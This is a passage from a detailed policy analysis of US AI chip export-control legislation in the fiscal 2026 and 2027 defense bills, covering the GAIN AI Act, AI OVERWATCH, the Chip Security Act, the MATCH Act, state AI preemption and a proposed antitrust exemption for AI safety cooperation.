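The House received the Senate's defense bill on 12 November but did not take it up, according to the action history in LegiScan's *US SB2296*. The agreed text went into a different bill, S. 1071. Senator John Cornyn had introduced that bill in March, and the Senate had passed it on 1 August, before Wicker added GAIN to the defense bill. On 10 December the House passed S. 1071 with the agreed defense text, which did not contain GAIN, and Trump signed the bill on 18 December.

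Shortly before the text came out, two unnamed sources told the news site Nextgov/FCW that GAIN would not be in it. The site's story, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*, listed Microsoft among the measure's supporters and Nvidia and the SIA among its opponents. Microsoft supported the measure even though Hood had said the company was not short of processors. As one of the largest American chip buyers, it would have gained a right of first refusal, and the November bill's exemption could have helped its data centers abroad.

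The public record shows that the House had not passed GAIN, that the SIA had asked congressional leaders to leave it out, that Sacks had worked against it, and that the final text omitted it. It does not show who decided to omit it. Several explanations fit these facts, and more than one may be true.

White House opposition is probably the best-supported explanation for the GAIN AI Act's removal. Akin reported in September that the administration feared the act would conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. GAIN would have required a certification for each of the H200 sales to China that Trump allowed in December. The ZTE provision of 2018 had failed in much the same way, after the Senate voted for it and the White House lobbied against it.

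The effect of Nvidia's lobbying is harder to judge. Nvidia and the White House both wanted GAIN removed, so its removal does not show which of them had more influence. Lobbying in the last few weeks seems not to have been decisive by itself, because the House Rules Committee had already refused in early September to allow a vote on the measure. The negotiators who removed GAIN kept the House's position.

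A committee chairman could also have refused clearance. Neuffer sent copies of his letter to the leaders of seven committees, including Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Warren was the senior Democrat on Senate Banking and one of GAIN's sponsors, so a refusal there would have had to come from its chairman, Tim Scott. In the House, it could have come from the Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast. It is unclear whether either man was asked or what he answered. Negotiators were also fighting in the same weeks over whether to override state AI laws, and they may have traded one AI provision for another.

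### The investment limits that survived

The same negotiators kept another Senate measure aimed at China, the FIGHT China Act, which Cornyn introduced in March 2025. It restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, quantum computing, hypersonic materials and other technologies with military uses. The Senate added it to the defense bill by voice vote (LaRoss, 2025, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*). Like GAIN, it was not in the House version.

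Section 8521 of the final law amends the Defense Production Act and directs the Treasury Department to update its existing limits on American investment abroad. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* reports that the section extends these limits to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to a wider range of foreign companies.

This contrast rules out some simple explanations for GAIN's removal. GAIN's absence from the House bill made it easier to remove, but FIGHT had also passed only the Senate, and negotiators kept it. They were also willing to include economic restrictions on China in the defense bill, even though such restrictions authorize no military program.

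The comparison does not establish which of the remaining differences mattered. Section 8521 built on an existing Treasury program for reviewing outbound investment, while GAIN would have created a new right for American buyers. FIGHT limited investors, who are many and had already adjusted to the Treasury's rules, whereas GAIN would have mostly burdened Nvidia and a few other chipmakers. The White House had itself been considering broader investment limits since February 2025, but it opposed GAIN. In the House, investment rules normally go to the Financial Services Committee and export controls go to Foreign Affairs, so different chairmen had a say.

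FIGHT's backers had also been pursuing outbound-investment legislation for longer. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add an earlier measure to its defense bill, but negotiators removed that one too. A provision removed from one defense bill can therefore make it into a later one if its sponsors revise it and the administration becomes more willing to accept it.

### A similar condition by regulation

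Four weeks after Trump signed the defense bill, the Commerce Department adopted part of GAIN's approach on its own. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, BIS would consider certain chip sales to China case by case. Applicants must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that the export would not delay existing or new American orders for advanced chips. They must also state how many of the chips they have shipped in the United States. The rule takes account of "normal lead times", much as the November bill did.

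The rule does not give American buyers a right of first refusal on chips that a seller plans to sell to China. Still, it weakens the claim that certifying adequate American supply would be impossible in practice, since the government now asks exporters to do almost that. It also suggests that the administration could accept a condition protecting American buyers as long as Congress did not write it into law. Commerce can relax or drop the condition at any time, which it could not have done with GAIN. Banks returned to the defense bill in 2026 with a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act.

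## The three chip bills in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

A year after negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act, congressional leaders agreed to put three other chip bills in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect exported chips that end up in the wrong country, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that Chinese factories use to make chips. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the three bills had changed little during the negotiations. Congress had not yet released the final text, and the newest published version of AI OVERWATCH dated from July.

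### The ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the House Foreign Affairs chairman, introduced the first version of U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on 18 December 2025, the day Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA without GAIN. That version would have canceled every license for sending advanced AI chips to China and five other countries. BIS would then have had to refuse new licenses until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a strategy on the subject. The bill would have stopped, at least temporarily, the H200 sales to China that Trump had allowed that month.

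The Senate text is narrower but has no end date. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed it on 13 July 2026 as an amendment to the defense bill, and the Congressional Record for that day prints it in full. The amendment would require a license for any data-center chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips with high performance relative to their area. If the TPP is 21,000 or more, BIS "shall deny all licenses". Both rules apply to buyers located in a country under an American arms embargo, and to buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one.

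Suppose a Chinese internet company wants 10,000 H200s. At a TPP of about 16,000, the chip needs a license but escapes the ban. At least 15 days before approving the sale, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. It would also have to certify several things, including that:

- the sale would not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users;
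- shipments of the chip to China and Macau would not exceed half the number shipped to American users;
- the seller would screen out unauthorized remote users;
- an independent laboratory would test every shipment before it left the United States.

For example, if Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send at most 300,000 to China. BIS would have to refuse a request for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of about 36,000.

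The July text would have BIS certify that Americans had enough chips, whereas GAIN would have left that to the seller. Only two committees would be able to question BIS's figures before the sale.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate amendment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses that BIS must refuse | All covered chips, until two weeks after Congress receives a strategy | Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, with no end date |
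| Existing licenses | Ends them | Leaves them alone |
| Notice to committees before a sale | 30 days | 15 days |
| Congress's power to block a sale | Joint resolution on a fast track | None |
| American companies' data centers abroad | Exempts "trusted" companies from some licensing | No exemption |
| Who can change the thresholds | BIS, if an interagency committee approves by majority vote | BIS, after consulting the other agencies |

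The ban's cutoff therefore falls between the chips Trump had agreed to sell to China and the ones he had said he would not. Senator Jim Banks's office promoted this in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), saying the measure "affirms" the president's policy on the most advanced chips and writes into law the controls in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

Nvidia could still design a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and apply to sell it, much as it designed the H20 to fit the 2023 rules. The July text probably doesn't cover the H20 itself, because Banks and Warren left out the memory-bandwidth test that would have caught it under GAIN. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland notes, but it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months ending in October 2026.

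### Eighteen months or permanent

Press accounts of the ban's duration seem to conflict. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Banks's office reposted, said in July that senators had shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the updated bill would ban the sales permanently. Three days later Eastland gave the duration as "at least 18 months".

All three could be roughly right, judging by the July text. It sets no end date for the ban. But from 18 months after the bill becomes law, the head of BIS could change the technical definition of a banned chip by publishing a notice, so long as the change "poses no adverse impact" on national security. BIS would have to consult the two committees and give them 30 days' warning, but it would not need their consent. If BIS raised the limit from 21,000 to 40,000, for example, the B200 would become eligible for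 a license. The "two years" probably comes from the bill that Banks and Warren introduced in April. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, that bill would let BIS change the definitions 24 months after submitting an AI strategy.

If the defense bill becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the 18 months will end by early July 2028, leaving the Trump administration more than six months in which it could raise the limit. Under the April bill, it would have had a few weeks at most.

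The April bill required a majority of the interagency committee on export licenses to approve any change, which would have let other departments outvote Commerce. The July text replaced that vote with a duty to consult those departments. A court challenge would also be difficult because ECRA, which the act would amend, exempts most of BIS's work from the usual law on challenging agency decisions.

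Allowing changes makes sense because the computer threshold that Congress set in 1997 was out of date within three years, and a fixed limit of 21,000 will probably look low by 2028. But after the first 18 months, the July ban would depend largely on what BIS considered harmless. The November redraft may have tightened this part, which would explain why Lau and colleagues call the ban permanent.

### The license review that disappeared

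FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backed Mast's bill, compared the bill's license review with the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Commerce would have sent each proposed license to Congress, which would have had 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The Senate bill of April kept the 30 days' notice, according to a bill-tracking summary by FDD Action. The July amendment cut the notice to 15 days and contained no procedure for a resolution. Some later descriptions, including the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, still described Congress as having the power to block licenses, which fits Mast's original bill much better than the July text. Unless the negotiators restored the procedure in the unpublished final version, Congress would receive notice of a sale but have no special means of stopping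 it.

The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the president can veto a joint resolution. He would almost certainly do so, since the resolution would block a license that his own administration wanted to grant. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026, at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need about 30 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

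Mast's bill also gave Congress little time. If BIS notified the committees on 1 March, both chambers would have to pass the resolution, wait up to ten days (not counting Sundays) for the president to decide, and override his veto, all before 31 March. The bill provided for faster debate in both chambers, but it could not shorten the president's ten days.

In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

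Advance notice alone would still be useful. In November 2026, Mast's committee released records of chip licenses that Commerce had approved by May. Under the July text, the committee would have received each proposed license for China, with the buyer's name and the quantity, at least 15 days before approval. Members could have objected publicly before Commerce approved the license.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

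Chinese AI companies can use chips in other countries by renting remote access to them, and the July text did little to restrict this. It required BIS to certify that applicants had listed their remote users in China and seven other places, but it required licenses only when the chip's buyer was in a country of concern or was owned by a company based in one. A Malaysian company could buy Blackwell chips for its own data center and rent them to a customer in Shanghai without coming under the act.

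The Remote Access Security Act, which Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had tried to add to the fiscal 2026 NDAA, would let BIS require a license for the rental itself. It is not among the three bills leaders approved, but AI OVERWATCH contains a provision with the same aim. In the second week of November, Mast said the White House had added language on overseas data centers, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Eastland reports that McCormick supports the language.

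BIS's November rule applies only when a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips. If that ban has no minimum size, it would be stricter than the rule. For example, it would forbid a data center from renting 300 B200s to a Chinese company, even though their combined computing power, about 10.8 million TPP, is below the rule's threshold.

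A statute would also give the policy a stronger legal basis, since lawyers doubt that ECRA now lets BIS regulate rentals. But a general power over remote access would still let each administration decide whether to restrict rentals, just as ECRA lets them decide on chip exports, while a flat ban would remove that choice.

### The Chip Security Act and how to find a chip

Smuggled chips are a separate problem because the exporter may have a valid license for the first sale, or not need one. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican who sponsors the Chip Security Act with the Democrat Bill Foster, offered a version of it as an amendment to the House defense bill. The amendment would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies send abroad or move within a foreign country (House Rules Committee, 2026). The mechanism must allow "reliable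 verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

This wording requires detection but does not specify a method. Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the requirement as location verification. According to Eastland, the December version allows either location tracking or inventory monitoring, which could be as simple as regularly counting the chips in a data center.

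One way to check a chip's location is to time its answers. A server in Singapore sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

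Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 30 milliseconds to respond. A fast response can prove that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow one does not prove that it is in China, because ordinary networks also cause delays. The test also can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet, so inspectors would have to treat a long period without a response as a reason to visit.

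Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they operate outside the United States. Eastland writes that the software can track the location of processors for government audits. The announcement badly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate. It is much weaker evidence that tracking would work on smugglers, who might tamper with the software or keep the chips offline.

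Inspectors could not do this job alone. In the first year of the 1998 rule, they failed to reach most of the few hundred computers it covered, and Commerce has since approved hundreds of thousands of AI chips for Chinese buyers. Supporters also think exporters could benefit. A version of the act that Huizenga offered in 2025 suggested that better detection could let the government relax some controls and approve larger shipments to friendly countries (House Rules Committee, 2025).

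Tracking chips would not help with rentals, because a chip in Malaysia that serves a customer in Shanghai is still at its documented location. The Chip Security Act and the remote-access language therefore cover different gaps.

### The MATCH Act and foreign toolmakers

Limits on American chips give China more reason to make its own, but it still needs foreign machines to do so. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would restrict sales of these machines by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, sponsors the Senate bill.

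Representative Michael Baumgartner offered what appears to be a version of it as an amendment to the House defense bill in June. The text (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have officials identify "key chokepoint" equipment that China cannot easily replace. Its examples include deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a silicon wafer in place. Officials would also decide which Chinese factories make advanced chips and how to treat their subsidiaries and affiliates.

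In the December version, according to Eastland, American officials first negotiate with key allies, and the administration then imposes the controls on foreign companies. The United States can do this because its export rules cover some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. ASML, for example, makes light sources for its scanners in San Diego. The company expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The threat of American controls gives allied governments a reason to adopt their own, but could anger them.

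The negotiators softened a provision that, in earlier versions, would have barred companies like ASML from servicing restricted scanners already in Chinese factories. The companies will now need American permission to do this servicing. Scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon and need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing could have reduced Chinese production within months, while a ban on sales affects only future capacity.

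Eastland calls this a small win for the toolmakers. Its size depends on how BIS handles license applications, since refusing all of them would have the same effect as a ban, while approving them routinely would keep the old machines running. Sponsors who distrust the administration's licensing decisions have therefore still left an important decision to the administration.

Of the three bills, MATCH is the most vulnerable to the objection that *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) bases on the 1998 satellite rule, because the bill gives foreign toolmakers a reason to replace their American parts. Replacing the parts in a machine as complicated as a scanner would take years, but satellite makers eventually replaced theirs.

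### From the committee vote in January to the clearance in December

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by a vote of 42 to 2. The committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI Overwatch Act* listed 15 cosponsors, including the chairmen of the House Intelligence and China committees. By July, the committee had also approved versions of the other two bills, according to *Tech*.

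The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill by 18 to 9 on 12 June after a week of closed sessions, as reported in MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A month later the bill's managers put all three chip bills in their manager's amendment. News of this came out on 14 July, the day Democrats blocked debate on the bill by denying it the necessary 60 votes, so the Senate never took up the amendment.

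The chip provisions were in a package that the managers intended to offer, not in the Senate bill itself. Banks nevertheless announced that he had "secured" his measure in the Senate NDAA, and in November the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, spoke of provisions "currently in the Senate version". Cooper and Burke were still using the committee's bill for their comparison in mid-October, and the Senate seems never to have passed its own version.

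The House passed its bill on 22 July without the chip measures. Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) confirms that the bill included the SAVE America Act, the voting bill over which Republicans had defeated the procedural rule in June.

The House probably passed the bill by 216 to 212, the tally given in Lee, in Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, and in ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports 219 to 206, but it also names six Democrats who voted for the bill and seven Republicans who voted against it. If 219 members voted yes, then 220 Republicans voted, which would require every seat the party won in 2024 to be filled and no Republican to be absent. If 216 voted yes, the number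 of Republicans is a more believable 217.

The tech industry opposed all three bills, though *Tech* noted that the lobbying differed for each. In November, *The Korea Times* cited a report that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents of limits on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad.

On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-center company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang admitted on 8 November to an affair with Alice Huang and resigned on 12 November. He returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. China denies that Alice Huang is a spy,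 and Jensen Huang has said he never believed she was one. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The revelations about enforcement mattered more for the chip bills. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. The Business Times reported that Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that the company had obeyed the law.

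The next day Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, described how the government had set its conditions for H200 sales. Commerce had shared its proposals with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese companies for comments. Teter then presented their position to American agencies on a call. The Straits Times reported this account in *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, citing a summary by Mast's committee. It is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of their changes.

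In November, lawmakers circulated new drafts of the three bills and of a fourth, the BLADE Act, which Eastland does not list as approved. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported putting chip restrictions in the final defense bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott gave the last approval the bills needed, shortly before opening a Senate Banking hearing with Huang as the witness.

At that hearing, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN, which would have given Americans first claim on those chips. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill.

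### Where the defense bill stood in early December

On 4 December, leaders expected to release the final text within days, and neither chamber had voted on it. The bill was still pending on 5 December, according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*.

Provisions on military cooperation with Israel had become more disputed than the chip bills. Twelve senators had asked leaders to remove the Israel provisions, including Warren, who supports all three chip bills. If the provisions stay in, she will have to accept them or vote against a bill that contains her own measure.

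The White House could still ask for changes, although Eastland wrote that the chip bills had "just survived" the stage at which it usually does so. Until the text is public, nobody outside the negotiations can check which version of each bill survived.

### The same stages in 2025 and 2026

| Stage | GAIN AI Act, fiscal 2026 | The three chip bills, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee of jurisdiction | No committee vote before the Senate added it | House Foreign Affairs approved versions of all three |
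| Senate | Passed the defense bill with GAIN, 77 to 20 | Managers included them in their amendment, but Democrats blocked debate |
| House | Passed its defense bill without GAIN | Passed its defense bill without the three bills |
| White House | Lobbied against it | Supplied language for AI OVERWATCH and comments on MATCH, but endorsed none of the bills |
| Clearance | Unclear whether anyone asked the committee chairmen | Scott gave the last approval on 3 December |
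| Final text | Left it out | Not public by 4 December |

The Senate passed a defense bill that contained GAIN, while neither chamber passed one with the 2026 measures. Yet negotiators dropped GAIN and agreed to include the 2026 measures. A Senate vote was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a chip provision to be included in the defense bill. This was possible because the negotiations were informal, so the scope limits on a formal conference did not apply.

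### Why the 2026 bills got further

In 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that GAIN's sponsors had avoided committee review. The same complaint would not have been fair against AI OVERWATCH, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved 42 to 2. The committee's chairman, who would normally have to clear an export provision on the House side, had written the bill himself. Still, committee approval was not enough to get AI OVERWATCH into the defense bill that the House passed six months later.

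The bills got into the manager's amendment three months before the Nvidia scandal broke, so the scandal cannot explain their inclusion. But it broke just as the bills were reaching final negotiations, the stage at which GAIN had failed after also getting through the earlier ones. The Business Times contrasts the silence of most Republicans in 2025 with their statements in November 2026, when Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. Nvidia, which had led the campaign against GAIN, according to Eastland, was now much less welcome in Congress.

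Along with the embarrassment, the evidence about Megaspeed and the H200 conditions probably mattered. Opponents of a statute had argued, in effect, that Commerce could manage chip sales by itself, which became harder to believe once members learned that Chinese buyers had been able to comment on the conditions for their own purchases.

The election gave both parties a motive to act. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, promised to work for the provisions. The Business Times argues that Republican leaders had an incentive to settle the terms while they still controlled Congress. This is plausible, but the incentive was limited because the new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a veto without Republican help. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they could write a stricter bill in the next Congress, but they chose not to.

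The change at the White House best fits the longer record. The Senate passed both the ZTE provision in 2018 and GAIN in 2025, but each was removed after the White House opposed it. In 2026 the White House helped draft one chip bill and sent technical comments on another. This was not an endorsement, and officials may only have wanted to influence bills they expected to pass anyway. The scandal and the election may also have persuaded them to take part. Mast disclosed their contribution less than two weeks after the first report about Megaspeed and within a week of the election, but it is not known when the drafting began.

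The sponsors had made this easier by changing AI OVERWATCH so that, on chip sales at least, it took away little that Trump wanted to keep. Mast's first bill would have stopped H200 sales that Trump had just approved. The July version allowed those sales to continue under conditions close to the administration's own, and banned chips that Trump already opposed selling. It also dropped Congress's fast track for blocking licenses and let BIS revise the limit before the end of Trump's term. GAIN, by contrast, would have added a new obstacle to every licensed sale to China.

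## Domestic AI provisions that defense bills have carried or dropped

ECRA, GAIN and the three chip bills all concern what foreign buyers can obtain, but the defense bill has also carried several large domestic AI measures since 2018, including a national AI research program and subsidies for American chip factories. These measures fund or coordinate work on AI, commission studies of it, or govern how the government uses it. None puts a legal duty on a company simply because it develops powerful AI models. In 2025 the White House tried to use the defense bill to override state laws that do impose such duties. In 2026 a few members of Congress tried to use it to let AI developers cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law.

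### A commission, a research program and chip factories

The fiscal 2019 act, which contained ECRA, also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its fifteen members, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, studied how AI would affect national security and advised Congress and the president, but had no power to make rules. Their final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long. The same act gave the Pentagon a legal definition of AI that members of Congress still use in bills on other subjects.

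The fiscal 2021 act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto, contained the National AI Initiative Act. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal work on AI and authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023. It addresses some of the same subjects as frontier AI oversight, such as testing systems and responding to failures, but Congress made it voluntary.

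CHIPS for America, in the same defense bill, let the Commerce Department pay companies to build chip factories in the United States. The Senate had added its version in July 2020 by a separate vote of 96 to 4, whereas GAIN never got a separate vote. The program had no money until the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $39 billion for the factories. The grants come with conditions, including limits on expanding in China, which a company can avoid by declining the money.

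The defense bill can also impose duties on private domestic businesses. The fiscal 2021 act included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned them. The House had passed an earlier version as a separate bill in 2019. The Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement in 2025.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Most AI provisions in later defense bills cover the government's own use of AI. The fiscal 2023 act required federal agencies to keep inventories of the AI systems they use. The fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares this to the 2018 ban on government use of Huawei and ZTE equipment. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the most advanced AI, including systems that might match human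 abilities, and to write security standards for the AI it buys.

The security standards come closest to regulating developers, because a company will have to meet them to sell to the Pentagon. A developer might then protect a model better for all its customers, since keeping a separate version for the military would be expensive. But the standards deal with dangers to the Pentagon rather than to the public, and a developer with no military contracts can ignore them.

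The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that in the committee versions of the fiscal 2026 bill, the House wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and more transparently, while the Senate put more weight on long-term coordination across the government and with allies. The House committee added an AI "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a system.

| Measure | Defense bill | What it mainly does | Duties on private AI developers |
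|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Fiscal 2019 | Studies | None |
| National AI Initiative Act | Fiscal 2021 | Funds research and coordinates agencies | None, since the risk framework is voluntary |
| CHIPS for America | Fiscal 2021 | Funds chip factories | None, though chipmakers that take grants accept conditions |
| Inventories of agencies' AI | Fiscal 2023 | Governs government use | None |
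| Pentagon AI rules | Fiscal 2026 | Governs government use | Only through contracts |

### The attempt to override state AI laws

States have been much more willing than Congress to regulate AI companies. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and at least 38 states adopted roughly 100 measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Senate Bill Would Halt Federal Funding for Trump's AI Executive Order*. California now requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, argued that companies could not reasonably follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no federal standard to replace the state laws.

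Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws first tried to pass it in the 2025 budget reconciliation bill. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but senators can strike out parts that have no real effect on the budget. In May the House passed a version that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, then tied the moratorium to federal broadband money so that it would count as a budget measure. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him but soon abandoned the deal.

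On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he was certain to lose. Still, the vote gave opponents a very effective argument when the idea came back in the autumn.

By November the defense bill was one of the few bills still likely to pass that year. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech lobbying group Chamber of Progress, called it "the last train leaving the station" in Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025). Mitchell (2025) reported on 19 November, in *Moratorium on state AI regulation reemerges as defense policy bill moves*, that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was leading an effort to add the moratorium to the bill. Both chambers had already passed their defense bills without it, so the moratorium's supporters needed the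 negotiators to add it to the final text.

The White House and its allies were still pressing for preemption in early December, according to Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*. David Sacks, who was also working to keep GAIN out of the bill, led the final push with Republican leaders' support. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that members of the defense committees in both chambers resisted. On 2 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that both sides were "kind of dug in". The same day Scalise told reporters that Republicans would not use the defense bill for preemption, according to Neenan (2025), in *Scalise*. The decision disappointed Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had all argued for a federal standard.

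White House opposition had helped keep the ZTE provision and GAIN out of final defense bills, but White House support was not enough to get preemption in. One likely reason is that blocking a provision takes fewer people than adding one. Negotiators could leave preemption out by doing nothing, whereas adding it would have meant asking the Senate to accept something close to what it had rejected five months earlier. Some senators might then have voted against the whole defense bill. Supporters also seem never to have agreed on a text, since Thune said the White House was still trying "to come up with something that works".

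A defense bill could have carried the AI moratorium despite its distance from defense policy. In July 2026 the House Rules Committee proposed allowing a vote on an amendment that would override state and local rules on recycling scrap metal and military equipment. That amendment at least concerned materials the Pentagon uses, while the moratorium would have covered many state laws with no military connection.

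Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December, the day after the House passed the final defense bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws in court. It also directed officials to put conditions on the money left in a federal broadband fund and told other agencies to see whether they could do the same with their grants.

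The order was weaker than the statute its supporters had wanted, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A state willing to risk losing the money and defend itself in court can keep enforcing its rules. On 17 December, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and ten colleagues introduced a bill to block the order. They also filed the bill as an amendment to a package of appropriations bills.

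The campaign for preemption seemed to have lost momentum by June 2026, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. A person familiar with the industry's thinking said the order had not achieved what many companies hoped. OpenAI had begun urging Congress to build on existing state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois.

### An antitrust exemption for work on AI risks

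In 2026, members of both parties proposed a domestic AI measure that the industry also wanted but that would leave state laws unchanged. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so if two AI companies agreed to delay their next models for two months of safety testing, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to limit supply. It might even do so without considering the agreement's benefits.

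These fears have discouraged cooperation on smaller matters too, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole said antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers. The article's writers helped develop the proposal they defend. They also admit that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, so an exemption would remove only one of the obstacles.

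Representative Bob Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed adding an exemption to the House defense bill in June. Companies could exchange information or help each other deal with any of six kinds of AI risk:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, contain or shut down an AI system;
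- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of the first three;
- theft or misuse by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security;
- weak protection against unauthorized access, if it could lead to one of the first four dangers or benefit one of those countries.

The amendment also covered exchanges meant to coordinate a delay or other limit on training, testing or releasing AI. Companies would first have to tell the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

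Suppose two developers find that their unreleased models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. They notify the government and then both wait 60 days while they improve their safeguards. If a customer sues, the developers have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. The exemption would not protect them if they had also used their meetings to agree on subscription prices.

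Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks filed a similar amendment to the Senate defense bill on 13 July. The amendment, which appears in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), required notice to the attorney general but not to the FTC. Ten days later the senators introduced a separate bill, which Latta and the California Democrat George Whitesides sponsored in the House.

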